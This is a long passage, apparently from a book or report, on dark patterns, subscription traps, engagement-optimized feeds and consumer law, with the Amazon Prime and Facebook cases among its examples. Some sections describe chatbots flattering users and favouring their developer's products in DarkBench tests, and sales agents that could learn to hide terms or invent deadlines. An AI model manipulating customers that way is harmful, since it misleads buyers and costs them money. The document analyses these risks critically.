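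People could join Amazon Prime with one or two clicks, but leaving took at least six clicks on a computer, across four pages with 15 options, and at least eight on a phone. Amazon internally called the cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's epic about the Trojan War. Clicking "End Membership" led to three more pages, which reminded people of their benefits, suggested other payment plans and repeatedly offered to let them decide later. Only the last of the five buttons on the final page ended the membership immediately. Amazon measured the success of the process by how many cancellations it prevented.

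### Why the clearer pages lost

The FTC alleges that Amazon's own researchers had been studying accidental sign-ups since 2016, and that Amazon tried clearer designs several times. In 2018 it tested a button labeled as starting a 30-day trial, a link labeled "No Thanks," and a more visible price. Sign-ups fell, and Amazon dropped the changes. In 2019 a senior executive told the Prime department to improve the page only in ways that didn't reduce sign-ups. In September 2020 Amazon introduced a clearer page across the United States. Subscriptions fell again, Prime looked likely to miss its financial targets, and by December executives had decided to bring back the old design.

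The public version of the complaint omits how far sign-ups fell, but an invented example shows why a clearer page can look like a failure. Suppose that out of 1,000 shoppers who see the old page, 100 start a trial, 25 of them by mistake. Out of 1,000 who see the new page, 70 start a trial, all on purpose. A conversion test would record a 30% drop, even though 25 of the 30 lost sign-ups would have been mistakes. Intended sign-ups fall only from 75 to 70, or about 7%. Some of the people who no longer joined might have been happy with Prime, so the whole drop isn't a measure of deception.

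One internal memo from 2020 said that clearer pages would reduce membership to people who had really meant to join, so projects to make pages clearer kept losing out to projects that added members. Another memo pointed out that experiments had always compared new designs with the existing page. Once a confusing page had become the standard, any honest replacement looked worse. The memo called the accumulated problem a "clarity debt."

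The disagreement inside Amazon also matched how the company measured each department. A separate design department, judged partly by how many customer frustrations it removed, argued for the clearer pages. The Prime department, which needed subscribers, argued against them. This supports the pessimistic prediction that a sales target will reward deception even when some of the people involved object. The disagreement doesn't show that competition left Amazon no choice. Executives asked in 2021 how rivals' sign-up and cancellation pages compared with their own, but Amazon was one of the companies best able to withstand a loss of subscribers.

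Pressure from regulators led Amazon to act after the internal arguments had failed. The FTC demanded information from Amazon in March 2021, and within two months Amazon had decided to change both processes. It began shortening the cancellation process in the European Union that year but didn't do so in the United States until 2023.

### What the court decided and what Amazon paid

Unlike a complaint, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025), issued shortly before the trial, describes evidence from both sides. Amazon employees testified that few customers joined Prime by accident, and Amazon's experts offered evidence that people understood the pages and could cancel easily. The FTC cited Amazon's own surveys, in which many people who canceled said they hadn't meant to join. It also had evidence that many people who started to cancel but didn't finish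 used no Prime benefits in the following 90 days.

The judge found that a reasonable jury could believe either side about whether the terms were clear, whether customers had really consented, and whether canceling was simple. The court ruled against Amazon before trial on one point about the sign-up process, because Amazon had collected customers' payment details before telling them Prime's terms and the law requires the opposite order. Screenshots were enough to prove the violation. The two sides settled eight days after the ruling, so no jury decided whether the design had tricked people.

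The FTC announced that Amazon would pay a $1 billion penalty and set aside $1.5 billion for refunds. It estimated that 35 million people had joined unwillingly or been delayed in canceling. Amazon did not generally admit the FTC's allegations (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment*, 2025). A spokesperson said the company and its executives had always followed the law (TheWrap, *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Allegations*).

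The order limits automatic payments to $51 per person, less than four months of fees at $14.99 a month, though the FTC described the refunds as full relief. These payments go to people who joined through one of the disputed pages and used Amazon Prime no more than three times in any 12 months. Others can apply if they used it no more than ten times. Any refund money left over goes back to Amazon.

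The settlement equals a tenth of one year's Prime fees, and about $71 for each of the 35 million people. If they paid an average of five months of unwanted fees, Amazon took in more from them than it agreed to pay, before the cost of any benefits they used. The public documents don't give the average, so we can't tell whether the designs were profitable overall. But a company that expected a similar penalty, and thought it might never get caught, could easily conclude that similar designs would be profitable.

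### One button in a video game

In December 2022 the FTC announced that Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, would pay $245 million in refunds over designs that led players to buy things by accident. Players could buy an item by pressing a single button, and the buttons did different things on different screens. Some people bought items while trying to look at them or wake the game from sleep mode. The FTC also alleged that Epic had used internal testing to make its cancellation and refund options harder to find, and had locked the accounts of people who disputed charges with their card companies.

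According to the FTC, more than a million users had complained about wrongful charges, so many customers noticed the harm. As with Prime, a simple confirmation step would have prevented many of the mistakes, but it would also have given people a chance to reconsider purchases they had made on purpose.

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets fined Epic about €1.1 million in 2024 over a different part of the same game. *Fortnite*'s shop showed countdown timers beside items, but some items were still available after their timers ran out. The authority also objected to messages such as "Get it now," because European law bans advertising that directly urges children to buy. This case is closer to what a sales agent might do, since an agent can invent a deadline or tell a child to hurry without using a confusing button.

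### How common and how effective dark patterns are

Regulators usually pursue large companies, serious harm and conduct they think they can prove, so these cases show some of the worst behavior rather than the average. The cases also depend on luck. The FTC says Amazon handed over fewer than 9,000 documents in the first year of the investigation, and that a leak to the press then revealed important material the agency had not received. Companies that tested a deceptive page and rejected it don't appear in the enforcement record.

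For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues used software to visit about 11,000 shopping sites, put products in carts and go as far as the checkout. They then grouped similar pieces of text and checked them for dark patterns. They found 1,818 examples on 1,254 sites, or about 11% of those visited. The most common were messages about low stock, with 632 examples. About 40% of the 393 countdown timers were deceptive, for instance because the timer restarted after reaching zero.

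Only 14 examples were hidden subscriptions like the one in the Prime case. That count may be low because the software looked only at text and never completed a purchase or tried to cancel one. It would also have missed a misleading color or layout. The 11% figure is therefore closer to a minimum for dark patterns of all kinds, although many of the examples, such as truthful low-stock messages, may do buyers little harm.

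The study also found 22 companies that supplied dark patterns to shops as ready-made software. A small shop could install a fake activity message such as "Anna from Leeds just bought this" without designing or testing it. Sales agents may spread bad practices in the same way, because one vendor's model can talk to customers on hundreds of sites whose owners know little about its training.

Luguri and Strahilevitz measured how such designs affect people's choices in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They told nearly 2,000 Americans that they had been signed up for a data protection service that would start charging them after a free period, and let them accept or decline. Some saw two plain buttons. Others saw a mild design that recommended accepting and made people who tried to decline confirm their choice more than once. An aggressive design added pages of information that people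 had to wait through, and then a confusingly worded question.

| Design | Share who accepted the service | Share of those acceptances due to the design |
|---|---|---|
| Plain buttons | 11.3% | – |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% | 56% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% | 73% |

The last column compares each group's acceptance rate with that of the people who saw plain buttons. In the mild group, for example, 25.8% accepted, 14.5 percentage points more than in the plain-button group.

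People with less education were more susceptible to the mild design. The aggressive design made participants angry, but the mild one did not. This suggests that a company doing careful tests would settle on moderate manipulation, which brings in many more customers without giving most of them an obvious reason to leave. It also suggests that regulators are more likely to hear about aggressive designs, which are less successful, because those are the ones that make people angry.

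In a second experiment, hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to decline were the most effective tactics. Emotional wording and claims about what other people were doing worked moderately well, and urging people to act immediately did not increase acceptance. In both experiments, charging more for the service made little difference to acceptance once dark patterns were present. Participants weren't spending their own money in the usual way, so real customers might pay more attention to the price, although the Prime and *Fortnite* cases suggest that customers don't always notice that they are being charged.

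### Money from people who forget

A sign-up that someone regrets costs them little if they cancel the next day. *Selling Subscriptions*, by Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, uses payment card records for ten popular services to study how many people don't cancel. When a bank replaces a card, subscriptions on the old one can stop unless the customer enters the new number, so a customer who has been ignoring a monthly charge has to decide whether to keep paying. Many more people left in months when their card was replaced, although nothing about the service had changed.

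They used this jump to estimate how long people would have stayed if they had been attentive all along. Inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. At the upper end, over two-thirds of revenue came from people not getting around to canceling. The estimate depends on a model of how people make decisions, and some may have left only because entering a new card number was a nuisance. The results also vary widely between services, which is a reason not to apply an average figure to subscriptions in general.

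A sales agent could explain a subscription accurately and still earn its operator most of its money from people who later lose interest and forget to cancel. Rewarding the agent for how long customers stay instead of how many sign up wouldn't solve this, because a customer who forgets to cancel and never uses the service counts the same as a satisfied one, and costs less to serve. To tell the two apart, the operator would have to count customers who use what they bought.

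### What changes in a conversation

Some dark patterns transfer easily from a screen to a chat. An agent can withhold the renewal terms until the customer has agreed, invent a shortage, or answer a request to cancel with one more offer. It can also ask why a customer is hesitating and respond to that particular worry, which a page can't do. But a customer who would never find the small print can ask "Does this renew automatically?" and get a direct answer. Hidden information was one of the most effective tactics in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, so an agent that answers such questions honestly could prevent a good deal of harm.

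A page is also much easier to use as evidence than a conversation. According to the court, Amazon adjusted the Prime page to individual customers, but it still used a limited set of designs that anyone could photograph. The judge only had to look at which page came first. A sales agent may hold thousands of conversations a day, no two of them the same. The shop will probably have a complete record of what the agent said, which is more than an investigator could get from a human salesperson. But one bad conversation doesn't prove a policy, and a company can always call it a malfunction. Investigators would have to show that the agent misled people regularly.

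Regulators may also have less evidence of what the company knew. Much of the FTC's case rested on emails and memos in which employees described the problem and executives decided not to fix it. If software writes the sales pitches, tests them and keeps the winners, the company could end up with an agent that deceives people and no document showing that anyone chose deception. FTC law doesn't generally require proof that a company meant to deceive, but such proof makes penalties easier to obtain and cases easier to win.

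Remedies are also harder to write for agents. The Prime settlement could specify the button Amazon had to remove and the words it could no longer use. An order about an agent would have to describe conduct, such as by requiring the agent to give the full price before asking for payment. That works for facts every customer needs, but it is much less clear how an order could stop an agent from describing the more profitable product more warmly.

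Research on dark patterns in chatbots has mostly studied behavior other than selling. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of behavior, including favoring the developer's own products, encouraging emotional attachment, flattery, and changing the meaning of a text when asked to rewrite it. Other models graded the answers and found such behavior in an average of 48% of conversations across the 14 models tested. Changing the meaning of a text was the most common, at 79%, and flattery the least common, at 13%.

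These figures don't mean that chatbots manipulate people half the time, because the prompts were meant to provoke the behavior, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and some of the categories are very broad. A model that carelessly changes the tone of a summary isn't doing what Amazon's designers did. The category most relevant to shopping is favoring the developer's products, and the results there show that a model can steer people even when nobody has prompted it to sell. The test didn't measure whether the models' responses changed what users did.

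*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined how users perceive such behavior by having 34 people compare manipulative answers with neutral ones. Participants often recognized manipulation by signs such as exaggerated agreement or one-sided descriptions, but they sometimes took the same signs for ordinary helpfulness. They also disagreed about whether to blame the company, the model or themselves. The study is too small to show how often users miss manipulation, but it suggests that biased advice may draw fewer complaints than an unexpected $14.99 charge, because it can feel like good service.

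### What American law forbids

The FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices, whether a company uses a web page, a chatbot or any other means. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, and leaving out an important fact can be enough. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition.

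A second law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, applies when a seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. The seller must clearly disclose the terms before collecting payment details, get informed consent before charging the customer, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Amazon argued that the law didn't cover Prime, because customers accept the offer only once, when they join. The court disagreed, so the same rules should apply to a renewing subscription that an agent sells in a chat.

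In 2024 the FTC adopted a stricter "click-to-cancel" rule. It would have covered subscriptions and similar offers in all media and set detailed requirements for disclosure, consent and cancellation, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court struck down the rule on procedural grounds in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required early analysis of the rule's effects.

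In February 2026 the FTC restored its 1973 rule, which covers little more than product-of-the-month plans, in which a seller ships items and bills for them unless the customer refuses (Steptoe, *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026*, 2026). The FTC began a new rulemaking in March, but it has not proposed any text and is still asking whether a new rule is necessary (Regulatory Oversight, 2026). The previous attempt took five years to get from this stage to a final rule. Meanwhile, the FTC still brings cases under the two older laws, and roughly 30 states have acted on their own (Jones Day, *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule*, 2026).

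### What European and British law forbids

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the most important European law for sales talk. It bans false claims, misleading omissions and undue pressure, and lists practices that are always illegal, such as falsely saying that an offer is about to end. It also covers literally true statements if the overall presentation is likely to deceive the average customer about something important. An agent that described only the faults of one vacuum cleaner and only the virtues of another could therefore break the law without lying, though a regulator would have to show that buyers formed a false impression.

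Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It applies only to services that publish their users' content, such as marketplaces and social networks, so it doesn't cover a shop that sells only its own goods. It also exempts most small companies and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers. Those practices include most attempts to sell something to a consumer.

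The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws written for AI. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously distort people's behavior. It also bans systems that do this by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act might therefore ban an agent that pushes people with heavy debts into ruinous loans, but it almost certainly wouldn't ban one that persuades someone to spend $15 too much on a coat.

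According to the Act's explanatory text, harm can build up over time, and ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. It is uncertain whether a small loss to each of a million buyers would count as significant harm, but a regulator could at least try the argument, since the article refers to harm to a person or a group. Article 50 separately requires companies to build chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require a chatbot to explain how it decides what to recommend.

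In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains rules much like those in the 2005 directive. The main change is that, since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. The government set a later start date for the Act's chapter on subscriptions, which covers reminders and cancellation.

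The laws differ less in what they say about lies than in how they treat an agent that tells the truth selectively:

| Law | A false claim that only two are left | A hidden commission in a seemingly neutral chatbot | True but one-sided advice from a shop's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Illegal | Usually illegal | Legal unless the overall impression misleads or the harm is substantial and hard to avoid |
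| EU directive and UK Act | Illegal | Usually illegal | Legal unless the presentation deceives or leaves out information buyers need |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Mostly left to the directive | Mostly left to the directive | Mostly left to the directive |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Illegal only if significant harm is likely | Illegal only if significant harm is likely | Probably legal |

The commission matters because it changes how a reasonable person would read the advice. Customers expect a shop's assistant to favor the shop, but they may think a general chatbot is on their side. In either case, disclosure may satisfy the law without protecting the buyer, since the labels in the product experiments did not significantly reduce steering.

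An agent is therefore probably legal in all of these places if it makes clear whom it works for, states the price and terms accurately, and then argues persuasively for the product with the highest margin. There are good reasons not to ban persuasion outright, since it is hard to separate from ordinary enthusiasm or useful advice. But the law does not cover a large share of the conduct in the book experiment, including much of the extra praise for sponsored titles and the faint praise for the rest.

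The planned EU Digital Fairness Act could narrow this gap. The European Commission has consulted on rules for dark patterns, addictive design and the use of personal data to exploit individual weaknesses, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, and companies would normally get time to adapt before it applied, by which point sales agents will have gone through many more rounds of optimization.

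## What engagement-driven recommenders did over time

Sales agents are too new to show the effects of years of optimization. But companies have already spent years optimizing recommenders, the software that chooses posts on Facebook and videos on YouTube, for a few measurable outcomes across billions of interactions. Company announcements, leaked memos and large experiments document much of what happened.

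### How a feed decides what to show

A recommender predicts how a person will respond to each available post, such as how likely they are to click, reply or share, or how long they will watch. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results into a score for each post, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The person's actual responses then become training data for the next round of predictions.

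The weight given to each type of engagement strongly affects which posts rank first. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from internal documents that Facebook's 2018 point system gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment. Its score is 0.30 × 1 + 0.01 × 30, or 0.60. A provocative political post with a 5% chance of each scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 30, or 1.55, so it ranks above the photo even if every comment is a complaint.

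Other services use similar formulas. Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether someone would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

People who write posts also learn from the ranking. If angry posts spread further, people write more of them, and everyone can end up seeing more of them. An A/B test misses this because both groups see posts from the same pool, just as a shop's test misses a price rise that affects both groups.

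### YouTube moves from clicks to surveys

Until 2012, YouTube chose which videos to suggest mainly by how many clicks they got. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) likens this to recommending a television show because many people flipped past it. The system favored videos with misleading titles or eye-catching thumbnails, whether or not anyone kept watching. YouTube therefore gave more weight to viewing time.

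YouTube's new system favored videos that led to a longer session overall, not just a longer view of the next video. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube reports that views immediately fell by 20%. A team judged on views would have called the change a failure, much as Amazon's Prime department did when clearer pages reduced sign-ups. But total viewing time rose, as YouTube wanted. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that households still spent several hours a day watching television, and that more viewing would bring in more revenue for video makers.

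Viewing time was also a flawed measure, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos and regret it. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime." Most people don't answer such surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict their answers. YouTube checks the predictions against real answers held out of training. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to focus on satisfaction.

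Optimizing for satisfaction wasn't enough either, because, as YouTube points out, someone may be delighted with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. So the company has people rate the quality of information in videos and trains software to copy their judgments. In 2019 it began demoting videos that came close to breaking its rules, and the time Americans spent watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

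Some of these corrections did little harm to YouTube's business. When it demoted sensational tabloid-style videos, total viewing time after two and a half months was 0.5% higher than it would have been without the demotion. This supports the optimistic view that a company can lose business by chasing shallow reactions. However, most of the evidence comes from YouTube itself, which had an incentive to publicize its successes. The figures also don't measure whether people were better off for watching more.

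### Facebook tries to measure meaning

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions," Fortune (2018) reported. To help decide how to weight different kinds of feedback, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds they found meaningful, according to KEYT. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, so the change was partly an attempt to replace a crude metric with one closer to what users valued.

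The company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests that August, the new ranking reduced time spent on the site but slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people who used Facebook each day. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

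Publishers and politicians adapted to Facebook's new ranking weights. BuzzFeed's chief executive told Facebook that employees felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform." One BuzzFeed post that mocked white people drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care, meanwhile, had trouble spreading. The social media team of a Polish political party estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

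BuzzFeed had its own reasons to complain, since its traffic had fallen by 13%, and the Polish figure is only the team's estimate. But Facebook's data scientists came to a similar conclusion, finding that misinformation and hostile content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favored. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, which is true but doesn't show whether the ranking made feeds angrier.

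Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare or comment on. Early tests on political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. According to an employee's memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change to other topics if that noticeably reduced "meaningful social interactions", a metric Facebook had introduced partly for users' benefit.

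Facebook was also slow to correct the weight it gave angry reactions. A staff member had warned that favoring emoji reactions could promote spam and clickbait, and in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation (Nieman Lab, 2021). The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports that Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight from five times that of a like to four times in 2018, and only later to zero.

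### What users say they want

The Facebook documents can't show how much of the anger came from the ranking and how much from the people users chose to follow. Milli and colleagues separated the two on Twitter in February 2023. They had 806 users rate the top ten tweets from their usual feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed, mixed in random order.

Compared with the newest tweets, the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24), and they made people feel worse about that side (0.17). Users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more overall (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less (0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the site, so people can spend more time on a service that shows them political posts they would rather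 not see.

Milli and colleagues then built a feed from the tweets each person had said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the other side was about as common as before. Ranking by what people ask for may therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided.

The study covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It may understate the long-run effect, because authors who had learned to write angrier tweets would have made the newest-first feed angrier too.

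### Experiments on attitudes and mood

Whether such feeds change people's lasting attitudes is a separate question. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, studied this with outside academics around the 2020 US election. In one experiment, they replaced some users' ranked feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on both platforms.

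Another experiment removed reshared posts. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for a group of Facebook users. Iyer (2023) summarizes the project's results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

The academics also studied people who stopped using the platforms. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, report how staying off the platforms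 affected an index of happiness, depression and anxiety.

| What changed | What people saw or did | Attitudes and mood |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | More political and untrustworthy content, less uncivil content on Facebook | No significant change in polarization |
| No reshared posts on Facebook | Less political news | No significant change in polarization |
| A third less like-minded content on Facebook | More content from the other side, less uncivil language | No measurable change in eight attitudes |
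| Six weeks off Facebook | Less political activity, mainly online | Polarization almost unchanged, mood better by 0.060 standard deviations |
| Six weeks off Instagram | Less political activity, mainly online | Polarization almost unchanged, mood better by 0.041 standard deviations |

The results on polarization are strong evidence that changing one person's feed for a few weeks or months does little to their politics. They don't contradict Milli and colleagues, who asked how people felt immediately after each tweet. A burst of anger may fade, as most persuasive effects did in the political experiments. Political posts are also a small part of what people see on Facebook, and people hear about elections from many other sources.

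The experiments changed only the participants' feeds, so they can't show what would happen if the ranking changed for everyone and publishers stopped tailoring their writing to it. The Facebook memos describe that kind of effect on publishers. The Polish party changed what it posted for all of its followers, including any who might later have joined a control group.

Meta's involvement is another possible concern. Michael Wagner, who independently observed the project, thought the studies were rigorous but that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. The academics had the final say over the analysis, though, and Meta could not block publication.

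Leaving Facebook improved mood by a small amount, 0.060 standard deviations, which would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar benefit from a later experiment during the 2022 French election, and a combined estimate of 0.05 across several studies. People who deactivated Facebook also tended to know less about the news.

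An average improvement of 0.060 standard deviations could mean that nearly everyone felt slightly better, or that 6% of people improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed. The US studies also included only adults willing to leave Facebook for the money offered. People who couldn't imagine giving it up, and who might have had the most to gain or lose, would have been the least likely to take part.

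Newer research suggests that the effect of a ranking change depends on what it removes. Putting the newest posts first reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased untrustworthy content, so its effects may have partly offset each other. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers instead used a language model to move only posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward political opponents, and this did change how people felt about the other side.

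Evidence on false beliefs remains mixed. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* notes that Americans rarely share political misinformation, and that earlier experiments in which people left Facebook produced conflicting results. Engagement ranking clearly changes what individuals see and how they spend their time, but the research suggests it has much smaller effects on their general attitudes and mood.

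### Google learns to show fewer ads

Google found that one of its short-run metrics was costing it money. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), by Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, describes how they measured whether people learn to ignore ads. An ordinary A/B test can't easily show this, because the immediate effect of showing more ads hides the slower change in people's habits.

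The researchers therefore ran the experiment in two stages. For about three months, one group of users saw the usual search results and the other saw a different version, for example with more ads. Then both groups saw identical pages, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked on ads had to come from what they had learned during the first stage.

To get results sooner, the researchers also compared people who had seen the new version for months with people seeing it for just one day. Both groups saw the same pages that day, so the comparison again isolated the effect of learning, and the researchers could track it as it happened.

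Suppose, for illustration, that extra ads raise Google's total clicks by 10% immediately, but over the following months people become 15% less willing to click on any ad. Google ends up with 6.5% fewer clicks than it started with (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935). If it had relied on a two-week test, it would have chosen to add the ads, because the test would have ended before most of the decline.

In experiments, people became less willing to click after seeing irrelevant ads or landing on poor websites, and more willing after seeing good ones. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for this, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) concludes that showing fewer ads can be neutral or even good for business in the long run.

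Google's decision to halve the number of ads is the clearest case of a company correcting a short-run metric in its own interest. A long enough test showed what it lost by annoying users, and that was sufficient reason to change without a regulator or unusual concern for users. The researchers worked for Google, and their findings don't include a full account of its profits, but the company is unlikely to have made such an expensive change just for appearances.

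Other companies may have less reason to do the same. When researchers hid 82% of the ads that Facebook users would have seen, the users spent only 6% more time on Facebook. If people barely react to a nuisance, a company that runs a long test will find that the nuisance is still profitable.

A shop could test a sales agent the same way. It could let half of its regular customers use the agent for three months, then offer the same agent to everyone and see whether the customers who had already used it were less willing to chat or take its advice. This should work well for a grocer but not for a mattress shop, whose customers rarely come back.

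### Lawsuits over addictive design

Some of the harms people attribute to engagement optimization have now reached American courts. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). A separate verdict in New Mexico came a day earlier.

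In June, a judge refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta then appealed the finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, the Associated Press reported in July in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

The verdict is compatible with the small average effects in the experiments. Jurors had to decide whether the companies had harmed one person who used the platforms as a child, while the US experiments measured averages among adults over a few weeks. Some users could be harmed even if the average effect is small, but a single verdict doesn't show how common such harm is.

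The money alone won't change how Meta designs its services. In 2020 the company took in $86 billion, or $6 million about every 37 minutes. The jury's finding that the companies were responsible for the design of their products matters more. If that finding stands and other plaintiffs win, companies will have a financial reason to look for harm that their engagement figures don't measure. Similar claims against sales agents would be harder to bring if each buyer lost only a few dollars.

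### How far the comparison with selling holds

In an interview with WNYC, Cristos Goodrow of YouTube compared ranking videos by clicks to a salesperson recommending the camera that most people buy. Goodrow argued that ranking by viewing time was more like asking customers afterward how much they liked the camera. By this reasoning, an agent trained only on completed sales is like YouTube before 2012, when it ranked videos by clicks.

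The comparison is a little unfair to shops. A purchase costs money, so it is usually better evidence of what someone wants than a click. Buyers can also return goods, demand refunds and leave reviews, but viewers can't get back the time they spent watching videos. A shop may see buyers' regret in its accounts, while YouTube had to build a survey system to discover viewers' regret. But most disappointed buyers don't return anything, and a shop may hear from each of them only once, whereas YouTube can observe the same viewer hundreds of times a year.

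The weak effects of feeds on political attitudes also offer only limited reassurance about sales agents. A feed changes what people come across, and most of its content is unrelated to the attitudes researchers measured. A sales agent talks to someone who is about to make a choice, and it needs to influence only that choice. In the book experiment, instructing the agent to persuade changed about a third of choices within a single conversation.

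Agents could also change faster than feeds did, because a language model writes its own sales pitches and training that rewards only the outcome can change them directly. Facebook's ranking could promote only what people had already posted, so publishers had to discover that anger spread.

Outsiders will also find sales agents harder to study than feeds. Milli and colleagues could collect feeds with a browser extension and compare them with the newest posts from the same accounts. Sales conversations are private and rarely repeat, and researchers have no baseline like the chronological feed to show what an agent would have said without optimization. Much of what the public knows about Facebook's ranking comes from documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave to Congress and regulators. Those documents existed because Facebook employed data scientists to look for the damage, and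 few shops that rent a sales agent will do the same.

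## Advertising, total spending and well-being

Companies have advertised to whole populations for generations. Economists have used that history to study whether commercial persuasion makes people spend more in total or mainly shifts their spending between products.

Greenwood, Ma and Yorukoglu (2024), in *You Will*, report that advertising has stayed at about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP) since the Second World War, while the money moved from newspapers to television and then to the internet. New ways of selling have largely replaced older ones, so some of what shops spend on sales agents may come out of their advertising budgets. But a dollar may buy more influence than it used to, so persuasion can increase even when spending is steady.

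### Western television in East Germany

The division of Germany created an unusually good natural experiment. West German television carried advertisements, and East German television had none until shortly before reunification. Most East Germans could watch the Western channels, but about a tenth lived too far from the transmitters or behind hills that blocked the signal. Whether they saw the advertisements therefore depended on where they lived, and hardly anyone in the East could buy the products until reunification in 1990.

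Bursztyn and Cantoni compared the spending of 9,305 East German households in 1993 in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*. Households in areas that had received Western television spent 0.8% less in total than similar households elsewhere, with a standard error of 1.4 points. This difference is not statistically detectable, and the estimate makes an increase of more than about 1.5% unlikely. The two groups were also about equally likely to save and to borrow.

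Households with Western television did spend their money differently. They spent 1.5% more on a category of goods than households without Western television for each extra minute a day of advertising that category had received on West German television in the 1980s. By 1998 this difference had disappeared.

The advertisements seem to have changed what people bought but not how much they spent. However, all of East Germany had Western television by the end of 1990, so both groups had seen about three years of advertisements by the time of the survey, and an earlier difference in total spending could have faded. Some households may also have wanted to spend more but been unable to. West German television showed less than 20 minutes of advertising a day, so the result is weak evidence about a country with far more of it.

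### A model in which advertising makes people work more

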